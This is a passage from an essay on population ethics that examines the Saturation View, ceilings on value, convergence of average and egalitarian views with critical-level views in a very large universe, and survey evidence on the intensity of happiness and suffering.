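In a small population, variety makes almost no difference, so the view behaves like the total view. MacAskill thinks two blissful clones are much better than one, and on the full view the second adds almost as much value as the first. The view therefore differs from Kent's replication futility and from the theory that identical experiences are literally one experience. That theory would give no value to a copy but full value to a life that differed only in the colour of a background object.

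### What it would build

To apply the Saturation View to the fixed-budget example, we have to add types of life. Suppose there are many types, all with the usual resource requirements, and that they don't affect one another's places in the landscape. The best plan is then R/2 lives at level 1, divided equally among the types. So diminishing returns to similar lives lead to variety, but they don't by themselves lead to better lives than the total view recommends.

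If some types of life need more resources than others, variety means giving up some welfare. Suppose there are only two types, one of which needs twice as many resources to produce the same welfare, and that on the Saturation View each type contributes x/(x + 1) when its lives have a total welfare of x. A civilisation following the total view would create no lives of the type that needs more resources. One following the Saturation View, if it had abundant resources, would devote about 59% of them to that type and end up with about 71% of the greatest possible total welfare.

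On this view, a future of extremely happy and varied lives could still miss most of the available value if all those lives were broadly human. Forethought therefore thinks the view makes an ideal future a narrow target, and suggests that people might need to coordinate to reach that future, since everyone might otherwise choose the same best life for themselves.

### How it avoids repugnance and fanaticism

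Forethought begins with a world that has 10⁴⁹ lives of each outer type at level 10, so its value is just below 9. Adding 10¹⁰⁰ lives of the central type at level 0.001 makes it very slightly better. The next step in the Mere Addition Paradox would be to make everyone equal at a slightly higher average. But that average would be only just above 0.001, and lives of the outer types can't go below 0.01, so everyone would have to become the central type. A world with only that type can't reach a value of 1, so losing the variety would make the world worse, which blocks the argument towards the Repugnant Conclusion.

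The argument depends mostly on what MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement, the assumption that barely good lives can't produce as much value as better lives can, however many there are and however we arrange them. The toy version guarantees this by restricting barely good lives to the central cell. Without that restriction, enough lives at 0.001, spread over all the types, would beat any world of excellent lives, because they could get closer to the ceiling of 9.

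Lammens called the assumption wishful thinking and an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might be more varied than excellent ones. Forethought offers two defences. First, we could treat the landscape as a way of expressing which variety is worth having, and let our reaction to the Repugnant Conclusion help shape it. Second, we could argue that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, never occur in a barely good form, although others, such as a bike ride, can be almost neutral. The first defence is coherent, but the view then gives us no independent reason to reject the Repugnant Conclusion. The second is more informative, but it works only for single experiences, not for whole lives.

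A later commenter on Forethought's post argued that lives in which creative insight and terrible pain almost cancel out could be endlessly complex and all different, so enough of them would outweigh any population of excellent lives. MacAskill prefers to apply the view to experiences, and accepts a version of the Repugnant Conclusion with these lives because he doesn't find it repugnant. But applying the toy version to experiences has a stranger result, because a world could be worth about 5 even if every person in it suffered twice as much as they enjoyed. This can happen if everyone's joys are varied and everyone's pains are of the same corner type, since the joys can then contribute nearly 9 and the pains can subtract at most 4.

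The ceiling on value also prevents fanaticism. If a guaranteed outcome is worth 4.5 and no outcome can be worth more than 9, a gamble between a prize and nothing can be better only if the chance of winning is more than one half.

It also explains where to stop in a series of trades that each multiply total welfare by ten but reduce the probability of getting it by 0.1% of its current value. Suppose the starting point is 600 units divided equally among the eight outer types, which has a value of 8.85. The first trade raises this value to about 8.985 and the second to about 8.998, so both are worth making. The third could add only about 0.001, which isn't worth a 0.1% reduction in the probability. Stopping here makes sense on this view because even ten times as much welfare would only add more of what the world already has in abundance.

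### Why should there be a ceiling?

A reader of Forethought's summary asked why value should have a hard ceiling when a logarithm also gives diminishing returns. A logarithm would bring back the two problems at larger numbers. For example, if each cell of the toy grid contributed the base-10 logarithm of 1 + x, the world with 10⁴⁹ lives of each outer type would be worth about 449, and a little over 10⁴⁵² lives at level 0.001 would be worth more.

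MacAskill answers that there is only so much of the landscape to fill, and that no number of copies of one life, even an excellent one, could be better than some highly varied world. This is a good reason to limit the value of each type, but it doesn't show that the limits add up to a finite total, which the view also needs. If a civilisation could keep discovering new kinds of experience as valuable as the old ones, total value would have no ceiling. MacAskill allows that we might accept the limit mainly because the resulting theory has attractive implications.

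Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the formula itself. It argues that "variety creates value through discovery", as people work out in their own lives what is worth caring about, and that no planner can measure and score this in advance. This is a serious practical problem for anyone who wants to use the formula, though a formula could correctly describe which worlds are better even if nobody could calculate it.

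### Who benefits from variety?

Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. The people in Variety may never meet anyone unlike themselves, so perhaps no one ever experiences the variety.

A related critique is that the supposed beneficiary is a "reified referent", an imaginary being whom our language makes us treat as real. Suppose two people in sealed rooms will never learn of each other. Either both eat a wonderful meal, or one eats the meal while the other has an equally enjoyable massage. Neither person would be better off in the second case, so on this critique it can be better only from the viewpoint of an observer who doesn't exist. Defenders of variety can answer that nobody experiences the sum of welfare either. Critics reply that a sum at least gives each person's welfare its full weight, whereas the Saturation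 View discounts a person's welfare because of other people that person may never encounter.

Forethought replies that the claim that variety is valuable concerns the pattern of the whole world, not what is good for each person. Anyone who rejects all such claims must also deny that art, knowledge or nature has value apart from what it does for people. MacAskill adds that a varied life contains moments that could have been better, and we don't think those moments are wronged. If the boundaries between people don't matter morally, we should judge a varied world the same way.

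The comparison with art is the stronger reply. The comparison with a single life depends on a controversial claim about persons, and it leads back to the test with no memory of repetition. The reply about art shows that valuing variety isn't confused, but a defender of variety must still sometimes call a change better overall when it benefits nobody. That is a stronger claim than telic egalitarians need to make, since they need only call levelling down better in one way.

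If the view applied to whole lives, it could also favour giving a small benefit to someone with an unusual life over giving a larger one to a worse-off person whose life resembles many others. This is one reason MacAskill applies it to experiences instead. Kent warns that measures of similarity could help people dehumanise groups they dislike, and suggests treating any two people alive today as infinitely different.

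### Similar lives far away

The Saturation View isn't separable, because the value of an experience depends on how many similar ones exist elsewhere. In the forum discussion of Forethought's essay, Tobias Häberli found it very hard to accept that a deep and happy life could add almost no value because distant aliens had lived similar lives. We will probably never know whether such aliens exist.

Forethought replies that the effect is limited. If each experience affects only a tiny part of the landscape, two small populations will rarely overlap, and their values simply add up. On Ng's view, by contrast, a new life almost always changes how much other lives contribute. The function φ could also stay almost straight until there are very many similar experiences. One suggested form is within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line even halfway to its limit. And if trillions of exact replicas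 of ancient Egypt had already existed, it might seem sensible to create something else.

Häberli answers that this doesn't help with very large numbers, which are also what make the Repugnant Conclusion seem repugnant. Also, the more closely the view follows the total view, the less it does to solve the monoculture problem. MacAskill suggests that it might take 10³⁶ copies to get halfway to the limit for one type, but even a billion lives around every reachable star would total at most about 10³². If φ had the form x/(x + 10³⁶) and each life had one unit of welfare, the last of 10³² identical lives would still add about 99.98% as much as the first. A civilisation of that size would then have almost no reason to prefer variety.

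### Suffering and the lower limit

The hardest question for the Saturation View is what to do about suffering. Forethought considers three options:

- Bad experiences add up without limit, as on the total view.
- Bad experiences saturate, and the worst possible world is as bad as the best possible world is good.
- Bad experiences saturate, but the lower limit is further from zero than the upper one.

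The first option makes suffering dominate, because it limits how much happiness can count but not how much suffering can. In the toy version, happiness can never be worth more than 9, so just over 9,000 lives at −0.001 would outweigh any amount of varied bliss. The option also brings back fanaticism. A world with 90 lives at −10 and no happiness is worth −900. A near-certain utopia with a one-in-a-billion chance of 100 billion lives at −10 has an expected value of about −991, so the guaranteed suffering would count as better.

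The other options imply that varied suffering can be worse than the same amount of uniform suffering. MacAskill compares a hell in which everyone undergoes a different torture with one in which everyone is a copy of the worst-off victim. He thinks the varied hell is worse, but he is much more confident that varied happiness is better than uniform happiness. JKM wouldn't choose to alternate the worst torture with a slightly milder one, or the reverse, for the sake of variety, and would want only less suffering. Forethought suggests we could treat all suffering as a single type, so its variety wouldn't matter. But then every kind of suffering would count towards the same limit, and the existence of one kind could make all the others matter less.

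If the lower limit is further from zero than the upper limit, some large and varied population of suffering lives is so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it. This is a weak form of the lexical threshold view, and MacAskill isn't sure whether it is a problem.

Any lower limit leads to what MacAskill calls the cheap suffering problem. Suppose the toy world contains only 400 lives, all of one corner type at −10. Each of the four affected cells has a negative intensity of 1,000, so the world is worth about −3.996. Adding another 400 such lives would make it worse by only about 0.002, while adding one person of the central type at level 0.005 would make it better by about 0.005. On the symmetric view, adding both would therefore be better than adding nobody, even though the later victims would suffer exactly as much as the first.

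The problem may also affect how we judge existing suffering. A reader of the Forethought replies suggested that if animals' experiences are less varied than humans', the view could imply that factory farming is less bad than many people think. Whether it does depends on how many similar experiences it takes to approach the limit.

MacAskill thinks part of the strongest objection to the view is that extra suffering can make almost no difference to value, but he argues that every theory with a lower limit on value has a similar problem if it maximises expected value. Suppose there is an even chance that the universe is empty or that it already contains enormous suffering. We can do nothing, or choose an option that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. Near the lower limit, the trillion lives barely change the total value, so the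 second option has higher expected value. To avoid this, we must accept fanaticism about suffering or stop maximising expected value.

This shows that the problem isn't unique to the Saturation View, but it doesn't make the 400 extra victims any easier to accept. MacAskill suggests setting the lower limit astronomically far below zero and having suffering saturate very slowly, so that extra suffering would count for little only in worlds with vast numbers of near-copies, and not in ordinary choices. But the further the limit is from zero, the more a small chance of vast suffering can outweigh a near-certain utopia, which is the kind of result the ceiling on happiness was supposed to prevent.

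## Whether the choice of formula still matters in a very large universe

On the Saturation View, a civilisation that died out on the far side of the universe can change how much our lives are worth. The same is true on the average view, variable value views and most egalitarian views, and critics usually treat it as a fault. Because of this, if the universe contains enough lives that we can't affect, several of these views rank our options almost exactly as simpler formulas do. Some of the disagreement between them might therefore make no difference to what anyone should build.

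### Crossing out the lives we can't affect

Suppose we can create either population X or population Y, and a background population Z will exist whichever we choose. Write X + Z for a world that contains both X and Z. An axiology is separable if, for every X, Y and Z,

$$X + Z \text{ is better than } Y + Z \iff X \text{ is better than } Y$$

Someone with a separable axiology can cross out Z on both sides and compare what is left. The simplest way to guarantee this is to give each life a value that depends only on its own welfare level, and then add up the values:

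$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(w_i)$$

Views of this form are additive. The formula gives the total view if f(w) = w, the critical-level view if f(w) = w − k, and prioritarianism if f is concave. The average view isn't separable, because a new life at level 3 raises the average if everyone else averages 2 and lowers it if they average 4.

### How the average view becomes a critical-level view

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, by Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, proves that the average view agrees with a critical-level view when the background is large enough. The reasoning is short. Suppose the background contains m lives with an average level of c, and we add n lives with an average level of w̄. The overall average rises above c by

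$$\frac{mc + n\bar{w}}{m+n} - c = \frac{n(\bar{w} - c)}{m+n}$$

The numerator on the right is the critical-level value of the added lives, where c is the critical level. The denominator depends slightly on how many lives we add. But if m is vastly larger than n for every option, the denominator is practically the same across the options, so the one with the largest numerator ranks best.

For example, suppose we can create 10 lives at level 9 or 100 lives at level 3. If nobody else exists, the 10 lives have the higher average. If there is already a very large background population at level 2, the 10 lives have a critical-level value of 10 × (9 − 2) = 70, while the 100 lives have a value of 100 × (3 − 2) = 100.

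| Background lives at level 2 | Average after adding 10 lives at 9 | Average after adding 100 lives at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 |
| 100 | 2.64 | 2.50 |
| 200 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 | 2.07 | 2.09 |
| A trillion | 2 plus 70 trillionths | 2 plus 100 trillionths |

The ranking reverses once the background exceeds 200 lives, the threshold that the theorem in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* also gives for this case. The threshold grows in proportion to the size of the options, so if both options were a million times larger, the background would have to exceed 200 million lives. If the background's average wellbeing were above about 2.33, the 10 lives would rank best however large the background was.

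Variable value views behave the same way. In a huge population, the number that multiplies the average is already close to its ceiling, so a new life affects the score almost entirely by changing the average.

### The fixed-budget example with neighbours

In the fixed-budget example, the average view favoured lives at level 10 because nobody else existed. If there are m background lives with an average of c, the best level becomes

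$$w = c + \sqrt{c^2 + 1 + \frac{R}{m}}$$

up to the cap of 10. When m is much larger than R, the last term almost disappears and the formula is the critical-level one.

| Background average | Best level on the average view, large background | Number of lives |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | about 0.41 | about 0.85R |
| 0 | 1 | R/2 |
| 1 | about 2.41 | about 0.15R |
| From about 4.95 to just below 10 | 10 | R/101 |

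A background average of 1 therefore moves the best level from 10 to about 2.41. If the background average is zero, the average view recommends the same thing as the total view. If it is negative, the average view recommends a larger population with lower welfare than the total view does. People who chose the average view because they cared about quality may find this hard to accept.

The change requires a background that is large compared with what the budget could support. With a background average of 1, the best level is about 2.73 if R equals m and about 4.46 if R is ten times m. Once R is 79 times m, the best level is back at the cap.

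### Egalitarian views

An egalitarian formula can change in a similar way, but what it turns into depends on how welfare is distributed in the background as well as on the average. Take a version that multiplies the average gap between two people by population size and subtracts a quarter of the result from total welfare. Suppose half of a vast background population is at level 0 and half is at level 4. A new life then changes the score by approximately

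- 1.5w − 0.5 if its level w is below 0,
- w − 0.5 if w is between 0 and 4,
- 0.5w + 1.5 if w is above 4.

An extra unit of welfare therefore counts three times as much for someone below 0 as for someone above 4. This formula is prioritarian because raising a badly-off person brings them closer to everyone in the background, while raising a well-off person takes them further away. The background is so large that gaps among the new people hardly matter.

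Tarsney and Thomas prove this for a broad class of inequality penalties, including the one implicit in an average of equally-distributed equivalents. If that average uses square roots and the background population has an equally-distributed equivalent of 1, the limit is square-root prioritarianism with a critical level of 1. The best plan in the fixed-budget example then produces lives at about 2.09, the same level as for prioritarians who chose that critical level deliberately.

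The two kinds of view still differ, because the egalitarian formula makes the extra importance of a benefit to someone at level 1 depend on how well off distant strangers are. A discovery about those strangers' wellbeing could therefore change that importance.

Rank-weighted views converge on different rankings depending on their weights. If the weights fall towards a positive limit, a new life's weight approaches that limit as the background population grows, and the ranking approaches the total view's, provided nobody new is worse off than the worst-off person in the background. Geometric weights fall towards zero and lead to leximin instead. The best-life view ranks all our options equally if some alien beyond our reach is already happier than anyone we could create.

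### How large is the real background?

About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, roughly ten times the number alive now. Other animals are far more numerous. Tarsney and Thomas start with at least 10¹¹ wild mammals alive at any time, assume that one in ten dies each year, and multiply by the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. This gives at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. The true figures are probably higher, since most wild animals die much younger than these death rates imply.

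Many people would count a mouse as less than a human. Counting each mouse as a fiftieth of a human reduces the mammal figure only to about 10¹⁶. Weighting mammals by both lifespan and number of neurons in the cortex reduces it to about 10¹³, which is still a thousand times the present human population. So the background is easily large enough for most decisions that affect only people alive now.

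It is less clear that the background population is large enough for decisions about settling space. If ten billion people live on Earth at a time for another billion years, the future will contain about 10¹⁷ lives, but Nick Bostrom estimates that a civilisation of digital minds could support 10⁵². Compared with a future of that size, 5 × 10²⁰ dead vertebrates are negligible. In the fixed-budget example, they would leave the average view's best level at 10.

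Only aliens could supply a large enough background population for these decisions. Astronomers haven't detected the curvature they would expect if the whole universe were small, which implies that it is at least 154 times as large as the part we could reach. If civilisations are about equally common everywhere, more than 99% of them are out of our reach.

Suppose there are 153 other regions like ours, each with a civilisation that spends a budget of R on lives at level 1. Our best level on the average view is then about 2.42. If those civilisations had instead created only lives at level 10, the average view would give us no reason to create anybody, because more lives at 10 would leave the average unchanged and any others would lower it. If the other regions are empty, our best level is 10.

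The average welfare of beings we will never meet could matter as much as their number. If this background population is mostly small animals that die young, its average welfare is probably near zero and perhaps slightly negative. If it is mostly advanced civilisations, Tarsney and Thomas think that "all bets are off". We have to guess at this average to set the critical level that the average view implies.

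### What the background does to extinction risk

The size of the background also affects how much we should give up to prevent extinction on the average view. Tarsney and Thomas consider a present generation of 10¹⁰ people at welfare level 1, facing a 50% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future people from living at level 2. The table shows how much average welfare it would be worth the present generation losing to reduce that chance by one in a billion, if the background's average welfare is zero.

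| View | Background population | Loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 2 billionths of a unit |
| Average | 10¹³ | about 4 millionths of a unit |
| Average | 10²⁰ | about 0.02 units |
| Critical level of 0 | Any | 0.02 units |

With no background lives, even an enormous future can raise the average only from 1 to about 2, so its exact size hardly matters. With 10²⁰ background lives, each future life raises the average by a tiny but nearly constant amount, and the average view agrees closely with the critical-level view.

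The agreement no longer holds if the future population is much larger than the background population. If 10⁵² people could live at level 2 and the background is still 10²⁰, the critical-level view makes preventing the catastrophe about 5 × 10³¹ times as important as the average view does. Prevention is extremely important on both views, but they could have different implications for whether to accept a slightly higher risk of extinction in return for better lives if we survive.

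### Could we ignore the background?

Defenders of averaging could count only lives that begin after a choice, or only lives that the choice could affect. This would exclude the ancient Egyptians and the aliens. But it weakens the original reason for caring about the average, which was to make the world better and not just our part of it.

It can also set people with the same values against each other. Suppose Ann chooses now and Ben chooses later, and each cares only about the average welfare of people who live after their own choice takes effect. Ann can create someone at welfare level 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or someone at −1, who will live afterwards. Ben can then create three people at 5 or one at 6.

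If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben can ignore that life and will create the one person at 6, giving Ann an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben will create the three people at 5, because they raise his average to 3.5, while the person at 6 would raise it only to 2.5. Ann's average is then also 3.5, so she should create the miserable person. Both would have thought it better to have the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives Ann an average of 3.75 and Ben 5.

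If we include the background population, the average view still implies versions of both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion, in different circumstances. An additive view implies only one such conclusion, and its critical level determines which, so anyone who chose the average view to escape these conclusions has gained little.

People could also exploit the average view's dependence on strangers. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way holds the average view and everyone in Andromeda holds the total view. The galaxies can exchange only messages. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small animals with bland lives near level zero and send us proof. We would then have to act as if we held the total view. This is a reason not to give the average view to an AI that will have to deal with others, but it isn't a strong reason to think the view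 is false, since people can exploit almost any set of values.

### When value grows with resources

Convergence does not settle how much of the universe a civilisation needs to use. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a common-sense utopia in which a hundred billion people at a time live in our solar system. They are wonderfully happy, free to live as they like, and at peace, with very little suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether this future would be mostly great, meaning at least half as good as the best future we could realistically achieve.

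On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources used well. About 10²² stars are within reach, so a utopia around one of them would achieve roughly one part in 10²² of the possible value, and filling the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion. A mostly great future would need at least half of all reachable resources and would also have to use them well.

Forethought argues that the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others, just as the most successful books sell far more copies than most. If so, a vast civilisation of happy people could still miss most of the possible value by creating the wrong kind of mind. In the fixed-budget example, however, filling the budget with lives at any level from about 0.27 to 3.73 achieves at least half of the possible value on the total view. Whether the target is narrow in quality as well as scale therefore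 depends on how steeply welfare per unit of resources varies between possible minds, which is partly an empirical question.

Linear views also imply that a 0.001% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* considers a 10% chance instead, and acknowledges that intuition still strongly favours the guaranteed utopia. On a linear view, ordinary caution about risk can't explain this intuition. If we model caution by raising the probability to the power of 1.5, a 0.001% chance counts as about one in 30 million, but the best future is still 10²² times as valuable as the common-sense utopia.

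### Where the ceiling goes

A ceiling on value looks like the natural solution. It could apply to the universe as a whole or only to what our civilisation adds to it, and the two versions have very different effects.

A ceiling on the value of the whole universe changes little if the universe is already full of life. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, and our contribution would cover very little of the curve. Suppose the value of the universe is x/(x + 1), where x is total welfare, and the other 153 regions have already brought x to 1. The most we could add to x is then 1/153. If we add only half of that, we still add about 50.08% of the value we could have added, compared with 50% on a linear view. The ceiling also hardly changes which gambles we should take, since a 50.1% chance of our best contribution is still better than a guarantee of half of it.

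This also means that the average and total views can both be linear because one more life barely changes the worth of the next. If we are alone, though, x starts near zero, and the curve could bend sharply over the range we can affect.

If we put a ceiling on the value of our own contribution, that value doesn't depend on aliens. If the ceiling is low enough, the common-sense utopia can count as more than half as good as the best we could do. But this makes the value of an act depend on who did it, and can lead people to choose an option that is worse for the universe as a whole.

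Suppose aliens have produced either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal chances, and we don't know which. Plan A would add 10 units either way. Plan B would add 21 units if the aliens produced nothing, and none if they produced 10. The universe's total is then equally likely to be 10 or 20 under Plan A, and equally likely to be 10 or 21 under Plan B, so Plan B gives the better set of outcomes. But if we score our own contribution of x units as x/(x + 1), Plan A has an expected score of about 0.91 and Plan B only about 0.48. This scoring therefore violates stochastic dominance, a principle that even very cautious people usually accept.

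### Adding up goods and bads

A view with a ceiling on our own contribution also has to combine good things with bad ones. Let g be the amount of good in a future and b the amount of bad, each measured so that one unit is what a single star system could contain. Forethought distinguishes two methods:

$$V_{\text{separate}} = v(g) + v(-b), \qquad V_{\text{joint}} = v(g - b)$$

Separate aggregation applies the ceiling to goods and bads before combining them. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the ceiling. Let v(x) be x/(1 + |x|), which has limits of 1 and −1. If we must choose between 10 units of good with 1 unit of bad and 5 units of good with no bad, the two methods disagree:

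| Future | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | about 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | about 0.83 | about 0.83 |

Suppose a civilisation fills 10²² star systems with wonderful lives but devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to terrible ones. Under separate aggregation, the good contributes almost 1 and the bad, a single star system's worth, subtracts 0.5, so the terrible lives remove half of the achievable value. If bads instead add up without limit, and each star system of them subtracts 1, the civilisation is worth about as much as extinction.

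Raising the ceiling lets a future contain more bads before it loses much of its value, but it also lowers the value of the common-sense utopia relative to the best possible future. No choice of ceiling solves both problems. Suppose we replace x/(1 + |x|) with x/(K + |x|), where K is a million. A future can now contain a million times as much misery before losing half its value, but that misery still takes up only one part in 10¹⁶ of its resources. The common-sense utopia now has only about a millionth of the best possible value.

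Under joint aggregation, a future can contain much more misery and still score well. Even if a quarter of the 10²² star systems are terrible, the good exceeds the bad by 5 × 10²¹ units, and the future scores almost 1. But this method has what Forethought calls a scale-tipping problem. If a million galaxies of misery are exactly balanced by a million galaxies of happiness, the score is zero, the same as extinction. Adding one happy star system raises the score to 0.5, halfway to the best possible future, while adding one miserable system instead lowers it to −0.5. It is very hard to believe that one star system could matter so much in a future with two million galaxies.

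Joint aggregation also has strange implications for worlds that are already terrible. A world with 99 units of net misery scores −0.99. A coin toss between adding a trillion more units of misery and adding 99 units of happiness has an expected score of about −0.5, so the toss counts as an improvement. Removing the lower limit would prevent this, but it would make tiny risks of disaster decisive, as it does on the Saturation View.

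Forethought concludes that most plausible views are fussy, meaning that they rank very few futures as close to the best, and that the exceptions have serious problems. This seems right for views that start by adding up amounts of good and bad, but is less convincing for views that start with proportions. If we applied the average view only to our own civilisation, one terrible life in 10²² would barely lower the score, and a small utopia could do as well as a large one. That view has the problems that Ann and Ben illustrate, but these differ from the problems of joint and separate aggregation.

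### A future made of many factors

*No Easy Eutopia* also argues more informally that a future can lose most of its value through one mistake. It models value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. With scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the average score is 0.78 but the product is only about 0.02. If there are five independent factors and every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the expected product is about 0.03.

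The model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. A civilisation might spread suffering through space, and no product of positive numbers can represent that. We could let some factors be negative, but then two negative factors would multiply to give a positive score. With just one negative factor, increasing the others would make things worse, since a larger and more durable civilisation would produce more misery. So whether we should increase the other factors can depend on whether that one is positive.

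The result also depends on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well is probably more likely to get other things right. If the five factors always had the same score, the expected product would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03, and the chance of a product above one half would be about 13% instead of less than 0.1%. The true correlation is probably somewhere between these extremes, so the model may make great futures look rarer than they are.

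How rare near-best futures are affects what people should work on. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that a surviving future will be 10% as good as the best. Guaranteeing survival would then gain 2% of the best future's value, while making every surviving future ideal would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. If surviving futures were already 80% as good as the best, either change would gain 16%. MacAskill's case for prioritizing a better future therefore depends on most views being fussy and on how easily anyone can improve the future.

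### What cosmology could settle

Astronomers might eventually show whether the universe is much larger than the part we can see, and whether life arises easily. Evidence that life is common would make it more likely that the average view, variable value views and many egalitarian views agree with additive ones. But if the evidence showed that we are alone in a small universe, these views would disagree with additive ones as much as they do in the original fixed-budget example.

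If there are infinitely many lives beyond our reach, the average that would set the critical level may not exist, so we can't assume that the average view agrees exactly with a critical-level view. Suppose there are infinitely many lives at 0 and infinitely many at 2. Counting them alternately gives an average of 1, while counting two at 0 for every one at 2 gives an average of two thirds. We would need a rule for the order of counting, and we can't get one from observation.

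We also cannot learn by observation how happy anyone is in galaxies we will never see. Even complete knowledge of the universe would not settle the main ethical choices. The total view and prioritarianism both ignore the background population, so no discovery about aliens could make their supporters agree. They would still disagree about how much a benefit to a badly-off person matters, and someone who puts suffering first would disagree with both.

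## How far happiness and suffering can go

In the fixed-budget example, no life can go above 10, a life that goes wrong ends up at −10, and each further step up in welfare takes more resources than the last. These invented numbers stand in for facts about minds, and different facts would change which future is best according to several of the views. Most of the evidence so far comes from asking people about their own best and worst experiences or about imaginary populations.

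### The most intense experiences

Surveys usually ask people to rate pain or happiness from 0 to 10, which can suggest that the most intense feelings are only about ten times as intense as the mildest. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) proposes that the most intense feelings are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and occur often enough to matter for policy. Citing Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's survey, Forethought reports that over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

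In 2019, 110 people answered this survey through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy removed 13 who were probably bots or weren't answering seriously. The others recalled their most painful and most pleasurable experiences, rated them from 0 to 10, and then said how many times worse (or better) the most intense one was than the second most intense. The median answer was 2 for both pain and pleasure, and at least a quarter of the pain answers were 5 or higher.

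If each step down from the most intense experience halved the intensity, six or seven steps would reach a hundredth of it. But the survey asked only about the first step. Someone whose worst pain was a 10, second worst a 5, and others all between 1 and 5 would also say that the worst was twice as intense as the second worst, even though it was at most ten times as intense as the mildest.

The answers are also hard to take literally. On each question, about three in ten people gave ambiguous or inconsistent answers, such as rating the second most intense experience above the most intense. Among the rest, the average ratings for the two worst pains were 9.1 and 7.7, a ratio of about 1.2. When asked directly for the ratio, 86% of them gave a higher one than their own ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people use the scale evenly up to about 8 and squeeze everything more intense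 into the top. People may also exaggerate when asked how many times worse something was, and the survey provides no way to tell these explanations apart. The answers fit a simulation with many extreme experiences better than one with few, but a few people exaggerating wildly could produce the same pattern.

Surveys of extreme experiences also have to rely on memory, because researchers who contact people at random moments rarely catch a peak. In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Tomasik (2015) describes being unable to recall how awful past suffering felt. If this is common, surveys understate the worst pains. Most people have also never been near the limits of what a human can feel. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, for example, hope that none of their respondents had been tortured.

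They use a thought experiment to try to explain what a wider range would mean. A person starts in a neutral state, their pain increases very slowly, and each increase they notice counts as one step. A mind with a wider range would report more steps. But the number of steps doesn't determine how large each one is. If every step adds the same amount of pain, the pain at the fiftieth step is 50 times as intense as at the first. If each step makes the pain 10% more intense, it is about 107 times as intense.

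### Trading happiness against suffering

Another approach is to ask what people would give up for intense happiness. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. Forethought suspects both were exaggerating, and neither of them actually had to make the trade.

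People seem much less willing to trade suffering for pleasure when the suffering is someone else's. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman with only 14 participants. Pressing a button would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused, and nobody would press it for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. When the pleasure instead went to many people for a minute each, all but one participant said no number of people would be enough.

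Caviola and colleagues ran nine larger experiments with 5,776 participants, mostly Americans recruited online. In one, 474 people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants who were either extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with experiences like torture. On average, participants said that about 76% of the inhabitants would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. When every inhabitant instead alternated between happiness and unhappiness, participants said they would have to be happy 75% of the time. Both answers amount to about three units of happiness for each unit of suffering.

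Torture may simply be more intense than falling in love, so another experiment tried to remove the difference. Its 278 participants accepted that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, and that the people concerned would consider an hour of each exactly neutral overall. The average requirement fell to about 62% of people or 60% of the time, a ratio of roughly 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants chose either 50% or 51%. So some people do give suffering extra weight even at equal intensity, but many don't. (Ord's objection to the weighted view applies to those who do, because they would call a life bad on balance when the person living it would call it good.)

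These ratios should not be treated as general exchange rates between happiness and suffering. A further experiment used a scale on which 1 was very mild happiness and 100 was the best imaginable bliss, with matching negative levels for suffering. If "mild" meant 1 and "extreme" meant 100, then on the total view, extreme happiness for about 1% of people would outweigh mild suffering for everyone else, but participants required 62%. For mild happiness to outweigh extreme suffering, the total view would require just over 99% of people to be happy, while participants required only 82%. Participants took intensity into account, but gave it much less weight than the total view does.

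This makes it risky to apply the ratios to the real world. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and finds that the world's total becomes negative. Any such total also depends on which evaluation counts as neutral, as in the example of 4 people at 50 and 16 at 25. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that people required more happiness to push a button that would create a population than to call the same population good.

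### How people judge whole populations

The asymmetry disappeared when participants judged the addition of one person instead of a mixed population. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), adding an extremely happy person to a million neutral people scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, about equally far from the midpoint of 4. The result was similar when the world was empty or already held ten billion neutral people. This counts against the idea that most people accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a happy life doesn't make the world better.

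The experiments on population size show people caring about both the total and the average. In one, participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at level 100 with larger, less happy ones:

- They preferred 100,000 people at level 90 to the smaller civilisation.
- They were roughly indifferent when the 100,000 people were at level 70.
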